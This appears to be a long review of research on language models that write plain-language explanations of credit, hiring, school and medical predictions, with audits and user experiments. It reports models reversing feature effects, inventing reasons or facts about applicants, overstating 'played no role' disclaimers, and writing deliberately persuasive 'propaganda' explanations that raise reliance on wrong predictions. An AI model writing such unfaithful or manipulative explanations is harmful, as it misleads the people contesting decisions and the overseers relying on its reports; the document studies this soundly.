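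Average accuracy can easily hide the problem. Suppose one sign in ten is surprising, and a language model reverses 30 per cent of the surprising signs but only 1 per cent of the others. Its sign accuracy would still be about 96 per cent, the same as Llama's on the true tables, although more than three-quarters of its errors would be in the places that matter most. (The 30 per cent comes from tables that were false throughout, and the rate for a single odd entry could be higher or lower.)

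Language models can find such oddities when that is their task. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model that could only query medical prediction models and study their answers found planted flaws in 96 per cent of blinded runs. The test included only 24 flawed models, and a purpose-written script did as well. Still, the result suggests that the trouble with narratives comes more from the task than from the language model's ability, since an auditor has to report what looks wrong, while a language model given the SHAP prompt has to write a coherent story with reasons.

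### Perplexity as a test of the added reasons

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to pick out bad added reasons using perplexity, which measures how hard a text is to predict. Cedro and Martens later used the same measure for narrative form. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues hoped that silly claims would be harder for a language model to predict than sensible ones. This works for simple sentences. For a small version of Llama 3, "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy".

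They then altered 50 of the stories' added reasons by hand to make them less reasonable. Three were plain facts about the data, which left 47. Perplexity rose for 42 of these and fell slightly for five. The largest rise came from changing "few" to "many" in the statement that relatively few absences indicate consistent attendance, which makes it nearly self-contradictory. The largest fall came from changing a claim to say that going out often is associated with a higher chance of passing instead of a lower one, and one can at least imagine an argument for that.

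The method failed on the reasons that language models wrote for the false tables. These reasons had to justify absurd contributions, so their perplexity should have risen. For GPT-4o and Claude, it rose in some runs and fell in others. For Llama and Mistral Large, it fell in all four runs, by 4 to 18 points from starting levels of roughly 75 to 95. By this measure, Llama and Mistral Large gave more plausible reasons for false contributions than for true ones.

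The two tests differ in how the bad reasons were produced. The hand-made ones changed only a word or so of the original sentence, so the new word clashed noticeably with the rest. A language model that has to defend an absurd contribution comes up with a different argument instead of reversing a sensible sentence. Asked why two goals lowered a team's chances of the award, it could suggest that two scorers had to share the credit, so no single player stood out. That is an ordinary thing to say about football, so its perplexity would not be unusually high. Where the language model restored the sign, the reason would be the usual sensible one. The extractor also puts every reason into its own sentence, which probably smooths out some remaining oddness.

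He and Martens tried the method again on their own stories, found only negligible differences that they couldn't interpret, and dropped it. There is also a theoretical reason not to treat low perplexity as a guarantee of correctness. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that if a language model of a common type predicts some text accurately and confidently, there must be another text that has very low perplexity but that the model predicts wrongly. They were studying how to choose between language models, not how to check explanations.

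A better measure of plausibility wouldn't solve the problem, because a plausible reason may not be the one behind the model's prediction. The claim that customers who report bugs feel listened to would pass any such test, but it was false in the simulation. The asthma case is worse because the true statement sounds wrong. "Asthma lowered this patient's predicted risk" describes the model correctly, yet a filter for implausible statements would be more likely to remove it than the false version.

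## Audits of narratives for credit, school and job decisions

Two audits from 2026 looked at decisions that people might want to contest and compared each narrative with the real model attributions it was written from. One examined a single loan application in detail, and the other covered 400 adverse decisions and five language models. Neither included a template or asked readers about the narratives. A correct template would reproduce the attributions, so the errors the audits found also show how much less accurate the narratives were than the template would have been.

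### A 94 per cent risk of default

In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a credit-scoring system on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications and audited its explanations. The system averages SHAP scores with those from LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple linear model to predictions for slightly altered copies of the case. Phi-2, a Microsoft language model with 2.7 billion parameters, then writes a short explanation from the four largest contributions.

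The audited applicant is 34, rents, earns $92,000 a year and wants to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The system put the chance of default at 94 per cent. According to phi-2's explanation, the risk is high "due to their age, income, and home ownership status", and the venture purpose increases it further. Here are the main contributions next to what phi-2 wrote:

| Feature | Contribution | Effect on predicted risk | Effect in the narrative |
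|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount, $92,000 | +0.330 | Raises it | Not mentioned |
| Rents | +0.12 | Raises it | Raises it |
| Purpose, venture | −0.072 | Lowers it | Raises it |
| Income, $92,000 | −0.057 | Lowers it | Raises it |
| Age, 34 | −0.009 | Lowers it | Raises it |

The narrative omits the requested loan amount, which equals a full year of the applicant's income and contributed nearly three times as much to the model's prediction as any other feature.

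Pratama and Tseng propose three checks for such texts:

1. **Membership:** every feature in the narrative must be one of the drivers supplied in the prompt.
2. **Direction:** the narrative must have each feature raising or lowering the risk as its attribution does.
3. **Coverage:** the narrative must mention the feature with the largest contribution.

This narrative fails all three checks. It fails membership because it cites age, which appeared only in the applicant's profile and not among the four drivers. It fails direction on venture purpose, income and age, and it fails coverage because it omits the loan amount. Pratama and Tseng write at one point that phi-2 reversed three of the four drivers it received, but age wasn't one of them, so phi-2 reversed two and made up a direction for age.

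The prompt stated in words whether each of the four drivers increased or decreased the risk, so ambiguous signs can't be the cause here, though they may have been in the German Credit texts.

Pratama and Tseng suggest that phi-2's general beliefs about credit overrode the attributions. That fits the venture purpose, because lending to new ventures sounds risky, but it doesn't fit income. They list "high income is good" among the beliefs such a model would hold, and the attribution was consistent with it, but phi-2 wrote the opposite. Perhaps phi-2 took the label "HIGH" risk from the prompt and listed facts from the profile as causes.

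They also blame the error on unstable attributions. Among the 100 applicants whose predictions they explained, income pushed the prediction one way for 53 per cent and the other way for the rest. This is a good reason not to make general claims about income, but it doesn't explain the error, because the prompt gave the direction for this applicant.

The prompt probably made things worse because it requested a comparison with typical patterns but included no other cases. The narrative describes the applicant as similar to other high-risk cases in income and housing, a claim phi-2 had no information to support. None of the three checks would catch that claim, an added reason, or a wrong value for a feature whose direction is right.

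Pratama and Tseng write that the checks need no further call to a language model. Software can compare two signs quickly, but it first has to work out which direction a sentence describes, and the other audits use a second language model for that.

This is one narrative, from one prompt and a small model released in 2023. Pratama and Tseng state that it gives no estimate of how often such failures happen. It does disprove the claim in an earlier draft of the paper that the narratives accurately reflect the attributions. It also shows that a careful prompt does not guarantee an accurate narrative. Because Pratama and Tseng set phi-2 to always choose the most probable next token, this applicant would get the same wrong explanation on every run.

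### Four hundred adverse decisions

Van den Bulck and colleagues provide error rates. They trained random forests on four datasets and attached a decision to each unfavorable prediction. In German Credit, applicants with a high predicted risk get no loan. In a Saudi Arabian survey, employees who seem likely to leave get no promotion. Portuguese pupils who seem likely to fail the year must take remedial classes, and law school applicants who seem likely to fail the bar exam don't get in. The last three decisions are hypothetical.

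The researchers sampled 100 adverse decisions from each dataset. They gave five language models each person's profile and the three features with the largest SHAP values, and explained that a positive value pushes the prediction towards the adverse outcome. They asked the models for a narrative of at most 250 words addressed to the person. Another language model extracted the claims for scoring, as in the earlier study by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues.

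| Language model | Sign accuracy | Sign accuracy on its worst dataset | Rank accuracy | Value accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 98.6% | 97.7% (pupils) | 92.4% | 98.9% |
| gpt-4.1 | 94.4% | 91.7% (pupils) | 90.6% | 99.8% |
| mistral-large-2512 | 89.7% | 81.0% (credit) | 80.5% | 95.0% |
| ministral-14b | 76.2% | 67.8% (credit) | 72.8% | 92.9% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 71.2% | 60.5% (credit) | 72.5% | 95.5% |

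Each narrative covered three features. On average, gpt-4o-mini got almost one direction wrong per narrative, gpt-4.1 got about one wrong in every six narratives, and claude-sonnet-4-6 got about one wrong in every 24.

In 86 per cent of the errors, the narrative presents a favourable feature as a reason for the adverse decision. These errors are plausible because a rejected applicant expects to hear about drawbacks. The two small models described 51 to 59 per cent of favourable features this way, and claude-sonnet-4-6 did so for 3 per cent.

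These figures imply that roughly 40 per cent of the features in the prompts were favourable. A text that presented every feature as a drawback would therefore have scored about 60 per cent for sign accuracy without using the SHAP values. Compared with that baseline, gpt-4o-mini's 71 per cent is very poor.

The strongest models also did worse when the table showed counterintuitive effects. The credit model had three, such as the benefit of having no checking account. Claude-sonnet-4-6 and gpt-4.1 described these correctly 80 to 94 per cent of the time, well below their overall averages, while gpt-4o-mini never described them correctly.

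The researchers generated the texts in late October 2026, but gpt-4o-mini dates from July 2024 and gpt-4.1 from April 2025. The newest models probably make fewer of these errors. But small, cheap models still matter, because an organisation that doesn't want to send personal data to an outside company may have to run one itself.

### Experience that counted in the employee's favour

Van den Bulck and colleagues traced the plausible falsehoods to two causes. One is that the language model's prior overrides the table, which seems to have happened with the falsified football and school tables.

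The clearest example involves the Saudi employees. Having one to five years of work experience lowered the predicted chance of leaving, and so helped the employee, in every case where it appeared. Gpt-4o-mini reversed this effect in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment", which may be true of employees in general but doesn't describe how the prediction model behaved.

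The error affects women and younger employees more often, although gender and age as such do not cause it. In the sample, 53 per cent of the women had one to five years of experience, compared with 26 per cent of the men. The direction of the most important feature was therefore correct for only 37 per cent of women, against 70 per cent of men. For the same reason, it was correct for 34 per cent of employees aged 21 to 30, against 67 per cent of older ones.

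A similar assumption affected how gpt-4o-mini ranked features in the credit data. It put the checking account first regardless of its actual rank. The account was the top feature for 57 per cent of the men but only 38 per cent of the women, so the top feature was correct in 90 per cent of the narratives for men and 65 per cent of those for women.

### Reasons invented to fit the decision

The other cause appears when nothing in the table supports the decision. For a third of the pupils, all three features in the prompt pushed towards passing, but the decision was remedial classes. In these cases, Ministral-14b and mistral-large-2512 described strengths as risks. They told pupils who had never failed a class, "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past".

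A pupil with three favourable features could still get an adverse decision because SHAP values measure the distance from the average prediction, not from the cut-off. Van den Bulck and colleagues assigned remedial classes to anyone with a predicted chance of failing of at least 10 per cent, which covered 100 of the 130 pupils in the test data. If the average were 25 per cent and a pupil's prediction were 14 per cent, the pupil's main features could all point towards passing, but the prediction would still be above the cut-off.

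From an accurate narrative, this pupil would learn that the record is better than average and the cut-off is very low. The prompt contained the prediction and the cut-off, so a language model could have written most of that. But the prompt left out the average and required an explanation of which features drove the prediction and why the decision was adverse, which would probably encourage the model to find a fault in the pupil.

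The researchers chose cut-offs that would produce enough adverse decisions for statistical analysis, so such cases may be more common here than in practice. They won't be rare everywhere, though, because a lender that loses far more on a default than it earns on a good loan also has good reason to set a low cut-off.

GPT-4o-mini changed the facts about some of the Saudi employees. It replaced the employee's own value with the most common value among employees who were not turned down, then wrote an explanation to match. It wrote that people with outside job offers "have had limited external offers", and that this might suggest a lack of confidence in their current role.

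### One person, three prompts

To find out where group differences come from, Van den Bulck and colleagues generated narratives under three conditions. None of the random forests used protected attributes such as sex, age, race or health, and the prompt stated this. But the profile given to the language model varied:

- **Disclosed:** the profile includes the person's true protected attributes.
- **Withheld:** it leaves them out.
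- **Swapped:** it gives a false value for one of them and keeps everything else the same.

If two groups get different narratives when the attributes are disclosed, the cause could be the label or the rest of the profile. Swapping the label separates these. A difference that disappears with the swap comes from the label, and one that remains comes from the profile. Two of the findings show the contrast:

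| | Direction of top feature correct (gpt-4o-mini, employees) | Text mentions race and gender (claude-sonnet-4-6, law applicants) |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged group, true label | Aged 21–30: 34% | Non-white: 38% |
| Comparison group, true label | Aged 31 and over: 67% | White: 12% |
| Disadvantaged group, swapped label | 32% | 10% |

Presenting young employees as older made practically no difference to the errors, so their profiles caused them. Presenting non-white applicants as white reduced mentions of race and gender to the level for white applicants, so the race label caused the extra mentions.

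Withholding the attributes removes differences of the second kind but not the first. In the pupils' data, students in poor health more often had three favourable features and an adverse decision than students in good health (44 against 25 per cent). With health withheld, mistral-large-2512 still got fewer directions right for students in poor health (83 against 92 per cent), and so did ministral-14b (56 against 75 per cent).

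Withholding protected attributes from a model can even make its explanations less accurate, though it's unclear why. GPT-4o-mini invented a value for outside job offers in 6 of 38 cases when it had the attributes and in 20 of 38 when it didn't. The accuracy of the values it gave to women fell from 95.6 to 84.2 per cent when the attributes were withheld.

Van den Bulck and colleagues found 19 significant differences in faithfulness, none of them in claude-sonnet-4-6 or gpt-4.1. They attribute the differences in the weaker models to plausible falsehoods, though they list the cause of six as unclear. Women and young employees most often received the less faithful narratives, but not always. For example, when gpt-4o-mini explained credit refusals without the protected attributes, it got the order of importance right less often for applicants aged 30 and over than for younger ones.

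### What remains in the strongest models

A narrative can correctly state the direction of every feature's effect and still treat groups differently in content and tone. For example, when claude-sonnet-4-6 mentions race and gender, it does so in disclaimers, such as assuring the applicant that gender and race "played no role in this decision". These disclaimers appeared in 60 per cent of cases for Hispanic applicants.

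The disclaimer takes up part of the 250 words. When race was disclosed, narratives for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7 per cent of the features outside the top three, compared with 28.0 per cent when it was withheld. The law data has only three such features, so the loss is about four mentions in every ten narratives.

The wording of the disclaimer may be the larger problem. The prompt stated only that the model had not used race and gender. "Played no role" is a stronger claim, because other features can stand in for race, so a model that never receives it can still produce different results by race. An applicant who suspects discrimination might well drop the matter after reading the disclaimer.

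Claude-sonnet-4-6 accounts for 17 of the 34 significant differences in coverage, but this count overstates the problem. Most of the 17 reflect one habit, adding disclaimers, which the researchers counted several times. They used separate measures for mentions of race, mentions of gender and the share of protected attributes mentioned, and a single disclaimer raises all three.

More harmfully, GPT-4o-mini mentioned health in 27.9 per cent of its narratives for pupils in poor health and 1.8 per cent of those for pupils in good health. In nearly half of these mentions, it claimed that health affected the outcome, although it was told in the prompt that the prediction model didn't use health. Changing a healthy pupil's label to bad health raised the share of narratives that mentioned health from 2 to 44 per cent. Pratama and Tseng's membership check would catch these false claims, since health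 was not among the supplied drivers.

Some differences in coverage are harmless or even useful. Several models tended to mention a law applicant's undergraduate grades when the grades were good, and women had good grades more often. Van den Bulck and colleagues treat the resulting difference as legitimate personalisation because it follows from the applicant's own record.

The researchers measured tone by counting positive and negative words from a standard list, on a scale from −1 to 1. GPT-4.1 wrote less positive narratives for boys than for girls (0.37 against 0.44), and when girls were labelled as boys, their score dropped to 0.36. So the label caused the difference. The difference is small, since changing one word from positive to negative in a text with 20 words from the list would lower the score by 0.1. No one has tested whether readers notice it.

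Only claude-sonnet-4-6 and gpt-4.1 with the attributes withheld showed no significant differences between groups. With 100 people per dataset, the study could easily have missed small differences. Van den Bulck and colleagues worry that faithful explanations are becoming affordable only to well-funded institutions. This seems overstated on price alone, because at the rates they list, a 250-word narrative from claude-sonnet-4-6 should cost about a cent, even with a prompt of several thousand words. The need to keep personal data in-house is a more serious obstacle.

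### Perfect scores and untested advice

One narrative by claude-sonnet-4-6 got full marks for values, directions and order. It gives the 48-month loan term as the main problem for a German Credit applicant with a predicted risk of 70 per cent. It also correctly reports that a "critical" credit history counted in the applicant's favour, which weaker models got wrong.

The narrative then recommends a term closer to 18 months, a smaller loan and a healthier checking account. The prompt asked for advice on what to do next, but nobody had run the model on a shorter or smaller loan. The 18 months is the average among accepted applicants. Loan size wasn't among the three features supplied with SHAP values, so claude-sonnet-4-6 had no information on whether it had helped or hurt the applicant. The advice about the checking account is also a guess, and the model favours people who don't have one.

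The advice to shorten the loan is sensible and may be right, but none of the scores covers it, and it is the part of the letter an applicant is most likely to act on. A counterfactual test with an 18-month term could check it in advance.

### Errors that a template shares

A template whose blanks are filled from the attribution table can't produce most of the errors found in these audits. It can still reproduce faults in the table or in its own fixed wording.

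| Error | Example | Possible in a template? |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed direction | Income raises the risk of default | Only if the wording doesn't make clear which outcome a sign favours |
| Main driver missing | No mention of the $92,000 loan | No |
| False fact about the person | "Limited external offers" | No, unless the data is wrong |
| Reason the model never used | A pupil's poor health | No |
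| Content or tone that changes with race or sex | Disclaimers for law applicants | No, unless someone writes a rule for it |
| Decision left unexplained | Three strengths, then remedial classes | Yes, unless it also gives the average and the cut-off |
| Important fact hidden inside another feature | Earlier defaults, inside the loan grade | Yes |
| Unreliable probability | "94 per cent" | Yes |

In Pratama and Tseng's system, a record of earlier defaults ranks 16th of 17 features in importance, apparently because the lender's own loan grade already reflects it. An explanation built from the attributions, whether narrative or templated, will therefore mention the grade and leave out the defaults. Pratama and Tseng point out that such a notice could be accurate about the model and still mislead the applicant about the decision.

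The choice of attribution method matters in the same way. In their data, SHAP and LIME share eight of their ten most important features but rank them differently. Owning a home ranks first in LIME and eleventh in SHAP. Even error-free templates could therefore give the same applicant different main reasons, depending on the method.

The probability is also doubtful, because the system's predicted risks differed from actual default rates by about 12 percentage points on average. A fixed sentence would make "94 per cent" look just as certain as phi-2's text does.

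Templates can also add reasons, since a company might attach a stock phrase to each feature, such as "limited experience suggests less commitment". That phrase would be wrong for every Saudi employee whose short experience had helped, and would affect women and young people most, just as gpt-4o-mini's error did. But someone who noticed the error could fix it for everyone by changing one sentence.

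### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider its impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights to be adverse. The organisation must then explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right doesn't apply where EU law already provides it elsewhere, or where the law makes an exception. The European Commission publishes the current wording on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page.

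It is hard to say whether this already applies to a refused loan. A consumer manual from Austria's social ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), gave 2 August 2026 as the starting date. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, then amended the Act in July 2026, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national oversight. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027.

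The amended starting dates, reproduced in *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* on ai-act-law.eu, postpone the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part. The text therefore supports two readings. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027. An applicant could answer that Annex III already lists credit scoring and that the EU chose not to postpone Article 86.

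A template could satisfy Article 86, which doesn't require a narrative. The article doesn't set a standard of accuracy either, but phi-2's explanation would surely fail to meet its requirements because it omits the size of the loan, which was the main element of the prediction. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

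A false narrative harms such a challenge more when the person cannot detect the error. An employee with two outside job offers who reads that her offers were limited can see the mistake and complain. But an employee with three years of experience who reads that this counted against her has no reason to doubt it. She may wait a few years before applying again, or spend her appeal arguing that three years is enough, when the model had counted it in her favour. She could discover the error only by seeing the attributions.

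## An experiment on decisions made with and without narratives

A fluent explanation may change people's decisions, whether or not it is accurate. In May 2026, Marusich and colleagues reported an experiment in which 320 people recruited through Prolific made decisions with help from an AI's predictions. Some saw only the prediction, and others also read a narrative written by the language model that made the prediction. The experiment included no templated explanations or charts.

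### Twenty decisions each

Half of the participants judged whether people in US census data earned more than $108,000 a year, the original 1994 threshold of $50,000 adjusted for inflation. The other half judged whether secondary-school students had passed a course. For each case, participants saw the AI's prediction and a table of facts about the person, chose one of two answers and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then learned whether they had been right. Everyone did six practice cases and 20 real ones.

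GPT-4o made the predictions and wrote the explanations. Each participant was in one of four conditions, with 80 people in each:

- **Prediction alone:** no explanation.
- **Neutral:** the prompt asked GPT-4o to explain its prediction.
- **Mildly persuasive:** it asked for a brief explanation in a persuasive style.
- **Extremely persuasive:** it asked for "a propaganda and logical fallacies style".

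One census case is a 28-year-old married executive with a degree and capital gains of about $32,000, who works 28 hours a week. GPT-4o predicted that she earned more than $108,000. The neutral text gives six numbered reasons, such as the high pay of executives. The extreme text describes her as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph". All three texts explain away her short hours, the fact that most clearly counts against the prediction. The neutral text mentions bonuses, the mild one suggests a high hourly wage, and the extreme one calls the hours a strategic choice. GPT-4o had to state its prediction before explaining it, so it had little reason to give much weight to evidence against it.

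### Three hypotheses

Marusich and colleagues registered three hypotheses in advance:

| Outcome | Expected | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Similar with the prediction alone and neutral text, lower with mild persuasion, lowest with extreme | No significant difference between conditions (p = 0.44) |
| Reliance (share of decisions that match the prediction) | Higher with more persuasion | Conditions differed (p = 0.03), but reliance was highest with neutral text |
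| Confidence calibration (whether people are more confident when they are right) | Best without persuasion | No substantial effect |

Only neutral text raised reliance significantly above the level for the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The rise with mild persuasion fell just short of significance, and reliance seemed to taper off with extreme persuasion, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. An organisation that wants to explain its predictions fairly should find this more worrying than the expected result, because people followed the AI more often even when nobody had asked GPT-4o to persuade them.

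The experiment doesn't show that narratives have no effect on accuracy. Over 20 decisions, chance alone makes individual scores vary by about 10 percentage points. With 80 people per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of less than about 5 points between two conditions.

The researchers also ran unregistered exploratory analyses. People generally followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, most clearly when they saw the prediction alone. With explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some cases more. The share of people who outscored the AI did not differ significantly between conditions. It was 30 per cent with the prediction alone, 31 per cent with neutral text, 23 per cent with mild persuasion and 24 per cent with extreme persuasion.

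People also took longer to respond after reading extremely persuasive text. They may have struggled to decide, or they may have needed more time to read. The words appeared one by one, at an average of about 16 per second, which is much faster than most people read. The timer started when the last word appeared, so the response times must include a lot of reading. The extreme texts had about as many words as the others, but ornate prose may take longer to read.

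### How reliance can rise while accuracy stays flat

It may seem odd that people followed a fairly accurate AI more often without becoming more accurate. Suppose the AI is right in 14 of 20 cases, about the average for GPT-4o here, and one person makes the decisions with and without narratives:

| | Prediction alone | With narratives |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions followed (of 14) | 12 | 13 |
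| Wrong predictions followed (of 6) | 3 | 4 |
| Reliance | 15 of 20 (75%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Correct decisions | 12 + 3 = 15 | 13 + 2 = 15 |

The narratives lead this person to accept one more right prediction and one more wrong one. Reliance rises by 10 points, but the gain and the loss cancel out. In general, for decisions with two options and an AI that is right in a share a of cases,

change in accuracy = a × (rise in reliance on right predictions) − (1 − a) × (rise in reliance on wrong predictions)

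With a = 0.7, accuracy stays the same only if reliance on wrong predictions rises 2.3 times as much, in percentage points, as reliance on right ones. If both rose by 5 points, accuracy would rise by 2 points, because right predictions are more common. The experiment was too small to detect a gain of that size, so narratives may have helped a little on average.

With the prediction alone, 56 of the 80 participants scored no higher than the AI, so they would have done at least as well by following every prediction. Judged by average accuracy, then, relying more on the AI was hardly a mistake. But organisations usually give a person the final decision to catch the AI's errors, and a person who accepts more wrong predictions does that job worse, even if their average score stays the same.

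### One model as predictor and narrator

No separate model made the predictions, so there were no attributions against which to check the explanations. Every reason in them came from GPT-4o's general knowledge, like the added reasons discussed earlier. A narrative based on attributions can reveal a surprising effect, like that of asthma in the pneumonia model, but here GPT-4o could only argue for an answer using facts already on the screen.

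The experiment doesn't isolate narrative form either. In the published census example, the neutral text is a list, while the two persuasive texts are continuous prose. Marusich and colleagues acknowledge that the extreme texts differ from the others in more than persuasiveness, since they also contain exaggerated and manipulative language. Comparing the explanations with the prediction alone can't show whether people responded to the reasons or just to the presence of an explanation. That would take a placebic control, meaning an explanation that gives no real reasons.

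Participants also learned the truth after every case, so they could adjust their trust in the AI. A loan officer wouldn't get this feedback, because a bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays and never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Without feedback, people might follow wrong predictions even more.

GPT-4o was already dated when the paper appeared. The researchers ran the same prompts on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and found that the texts differed between conditions in much the same way, so they don't expect very different results from newer models. They compared the texts and the accuracy of the predictions but did not test the newer texts on readers.

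### The same pattern with loans and dog breeds

In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, described earlier, a GPT-4 chat made people much less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong. It also helped them correct their own mistakes. When people were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer 48 per cent of the time with the chat, compared with 35 per cent with no explanation. Agreement with the AI rose from 74 per cent without explanations to 89 per cent with the chat, but overall accuracy only went from 62 to 63 per cent. This result is close to the arithmetic in the example above.

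The plain dashboard gave similar results, with 86 per cent agreement and 65 per cent accuracy. People followed the AI more often once they could look at explanations of any kind, so most of the rise in agreement doesn't depend on fluent text. To make people more critical, He and colleagues also tried a scripted chat that prompted them to compare their own reasons with the AI's. It didn't significantly improve trust or reliance over the ordinary scripted chat.

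Naiseh, Zieni and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Help or Harm?*, asked people to identify dog breeds with an AI's help. They saw either a heatmap of the image regions that influenced the AI's prediction or the same heatmap with a narrative written by GPT-4o. The narratives made people more confident, especially when the AI was right, but didn't improve overall accuracy. People also accepted wrong predictions more often when they had a narrative. Since everyone saw the heatmap, the experiment tested the effect of adding a narrative to it, not of replacing it with one.

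### Doctors reading chest X-rays

People with medical training can also rely too much on text explanations. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students, none of them specialist radiologists, judged whether a chest X-ray showed a finding suggested by an AI, such as pneumonia. Each judged 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a text explanation and 20 with both. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time. It had learned to write its explanations from real radiology reports, so they described evidence in the image in the language doctors use.

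Across all the X-rays, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, people did 6.2 points worse with text alone than with a heatmap alone, and 7.3 points worse than with both together. They also liked the text, which only 2 per cent ranked last, while 41 per cent ranked the heatmap last. They estimated that the AI with heatmaps was 17 per cent less accurate than the AI with text, although the same classifier made all the predictions.

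Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct, not whether it was faithful to the model. Correct explanations helped when the AI was right, but could do harm when it was wrong. When the AI's suggestion was wrong and the explanation was relatively accurate, people were 10.1 per cent more likely to agree with the AI than when they had no explanation. A text can describe real features of an X-ray and still use them to support the wrong diagnosis, so checking each statement for truth wouldn't remove this risk.

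Text together with a heatmap worked best when good explanations came with right predictions and poor ones with wrong predictions. In those cases, accuracy was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation. Kayser and colleagues suggest that people could combine the two kinds of evidence. For instance, a reader who sees a text about fluid in the left lung and a heatmap centred on the right shoulder has good reason for doubt. But the benefit depends on the match between explanation and prediction, and a user can't know in advance whether a particular explanation is good.

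### Moles and skin diseases

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest figures on right and wrong predictions. In one experiment, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 skin images and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. A classifier's prediction was right for ten of the images and wrong for two. Besides the prediction, some participants saw a heatmap, similar images or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images. The table shows, in percentage points, how participants' accuracy with AI differed from their accuracy without it.

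| Help from the AI | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation produced the largest gain and the largest loss. It has the best overall result because there were five times as many right predictions as wrong ones: (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 is about 7.7. Compared with the bare prediction, the text added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. If people reacted in the same way to a less accurate AI, the text would do worse than the bare prediction once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58 per cent. An overall benefit can therefore say more about the AI's accuracy than about the explanation. (The overall differences between the four kinds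 of help weren't significant, but the extra loss from text when the AI was wrong was, with p = 0.035.)

In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians typed in their own diagnoses for a range of skin diseases. Wrong AI predictions had almost no effect on their accuracy, whatever the explanation. In an MIT News article about the version published in *Nature Medicine* (Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, August 2026), lead author Xu explains that clinicians check the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while non-experts use the explanation to form an opinion.

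That is plausible, and medical students relied on the AI more than the physicians did in the same task. But without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5 per cent of the time, so a wrong prediction could seldom replace a correct answer. The doctors in the X-ray study had an easier question, whether one suggested finding was present, so a wrong suggestion could lower their accuracy more. It would be risky to conclude from the skin experiment that expertise protects people from persuasive text.

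The text didn't help the physicians diagnose more accurately either. Their accuracy improved by 8.1 points less with the text than with the bare prediction, though this difference could be chance (p = 0.27). The text did make their confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with text and 0.08 without AI. This helps because a doctor who knows which diagnoses are uncertain can order a test or refer the patient.

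### Logic questions, where text helped

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a much larger benefit. They gave 80 university students ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 answered six of the questions correctly and four incorrectly. Each student saw its answers alone or with one addition: ChatGPT-5's explanation, an expert's explanation, or the probability that ChatGPT-5 gave to each option.

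| | Answer alone | With ChatGPT-5's explanation | With expert's explanation | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.5% | 72.5% | 55.5% | 47.0% |
| Chose the AI's answer when it was right | 62.5% | 89.2% | 68.3% | 55.0% |
| Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | 27.5% | 47.5% | 36.2% | 35.0% |

Students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations scored 24 points higher than those who saw only the AI's answer. About two-thirds of that gain came from accepting more of the AI's right answers, and the rest from correcting more of its wrong ones. These students were the only group to beat the AI's own score of 60 per cent.

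The gain in accuracy is large enough to take seriously, even with only 20 students per group. The gain in correcting wrong answers is less certain because it is based on only four questions, and ChatGPT-5 may have made an obvious mistake in one or two of them. The paper also gives the same test statistic for accuracy and for error correction, which is probably a copying mistake. A simple comparison of 38 corrected answers out of 80 with 22 out of 80 gives p = 0.009, but it treats four answers from one student as if they came from four students.

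The same researchers found no such benefit for visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern. In a study of 100 students, those shown an AI prediction did far better than those without one, but adding an explanation by Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't significantly improve on the prediction alone. In another study, of 27 students, accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent when the prediction appeared and was 48.8 per cent after an explanation was added. Only confidence rose after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

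Cohen and colleagues suggest that text suits the logic questions because both the question and the explanation are in words, while readers have to translate a verbal account of a puzzle back into shapes. They note that the studies also used different models and different explanations, so the cause could be something else.

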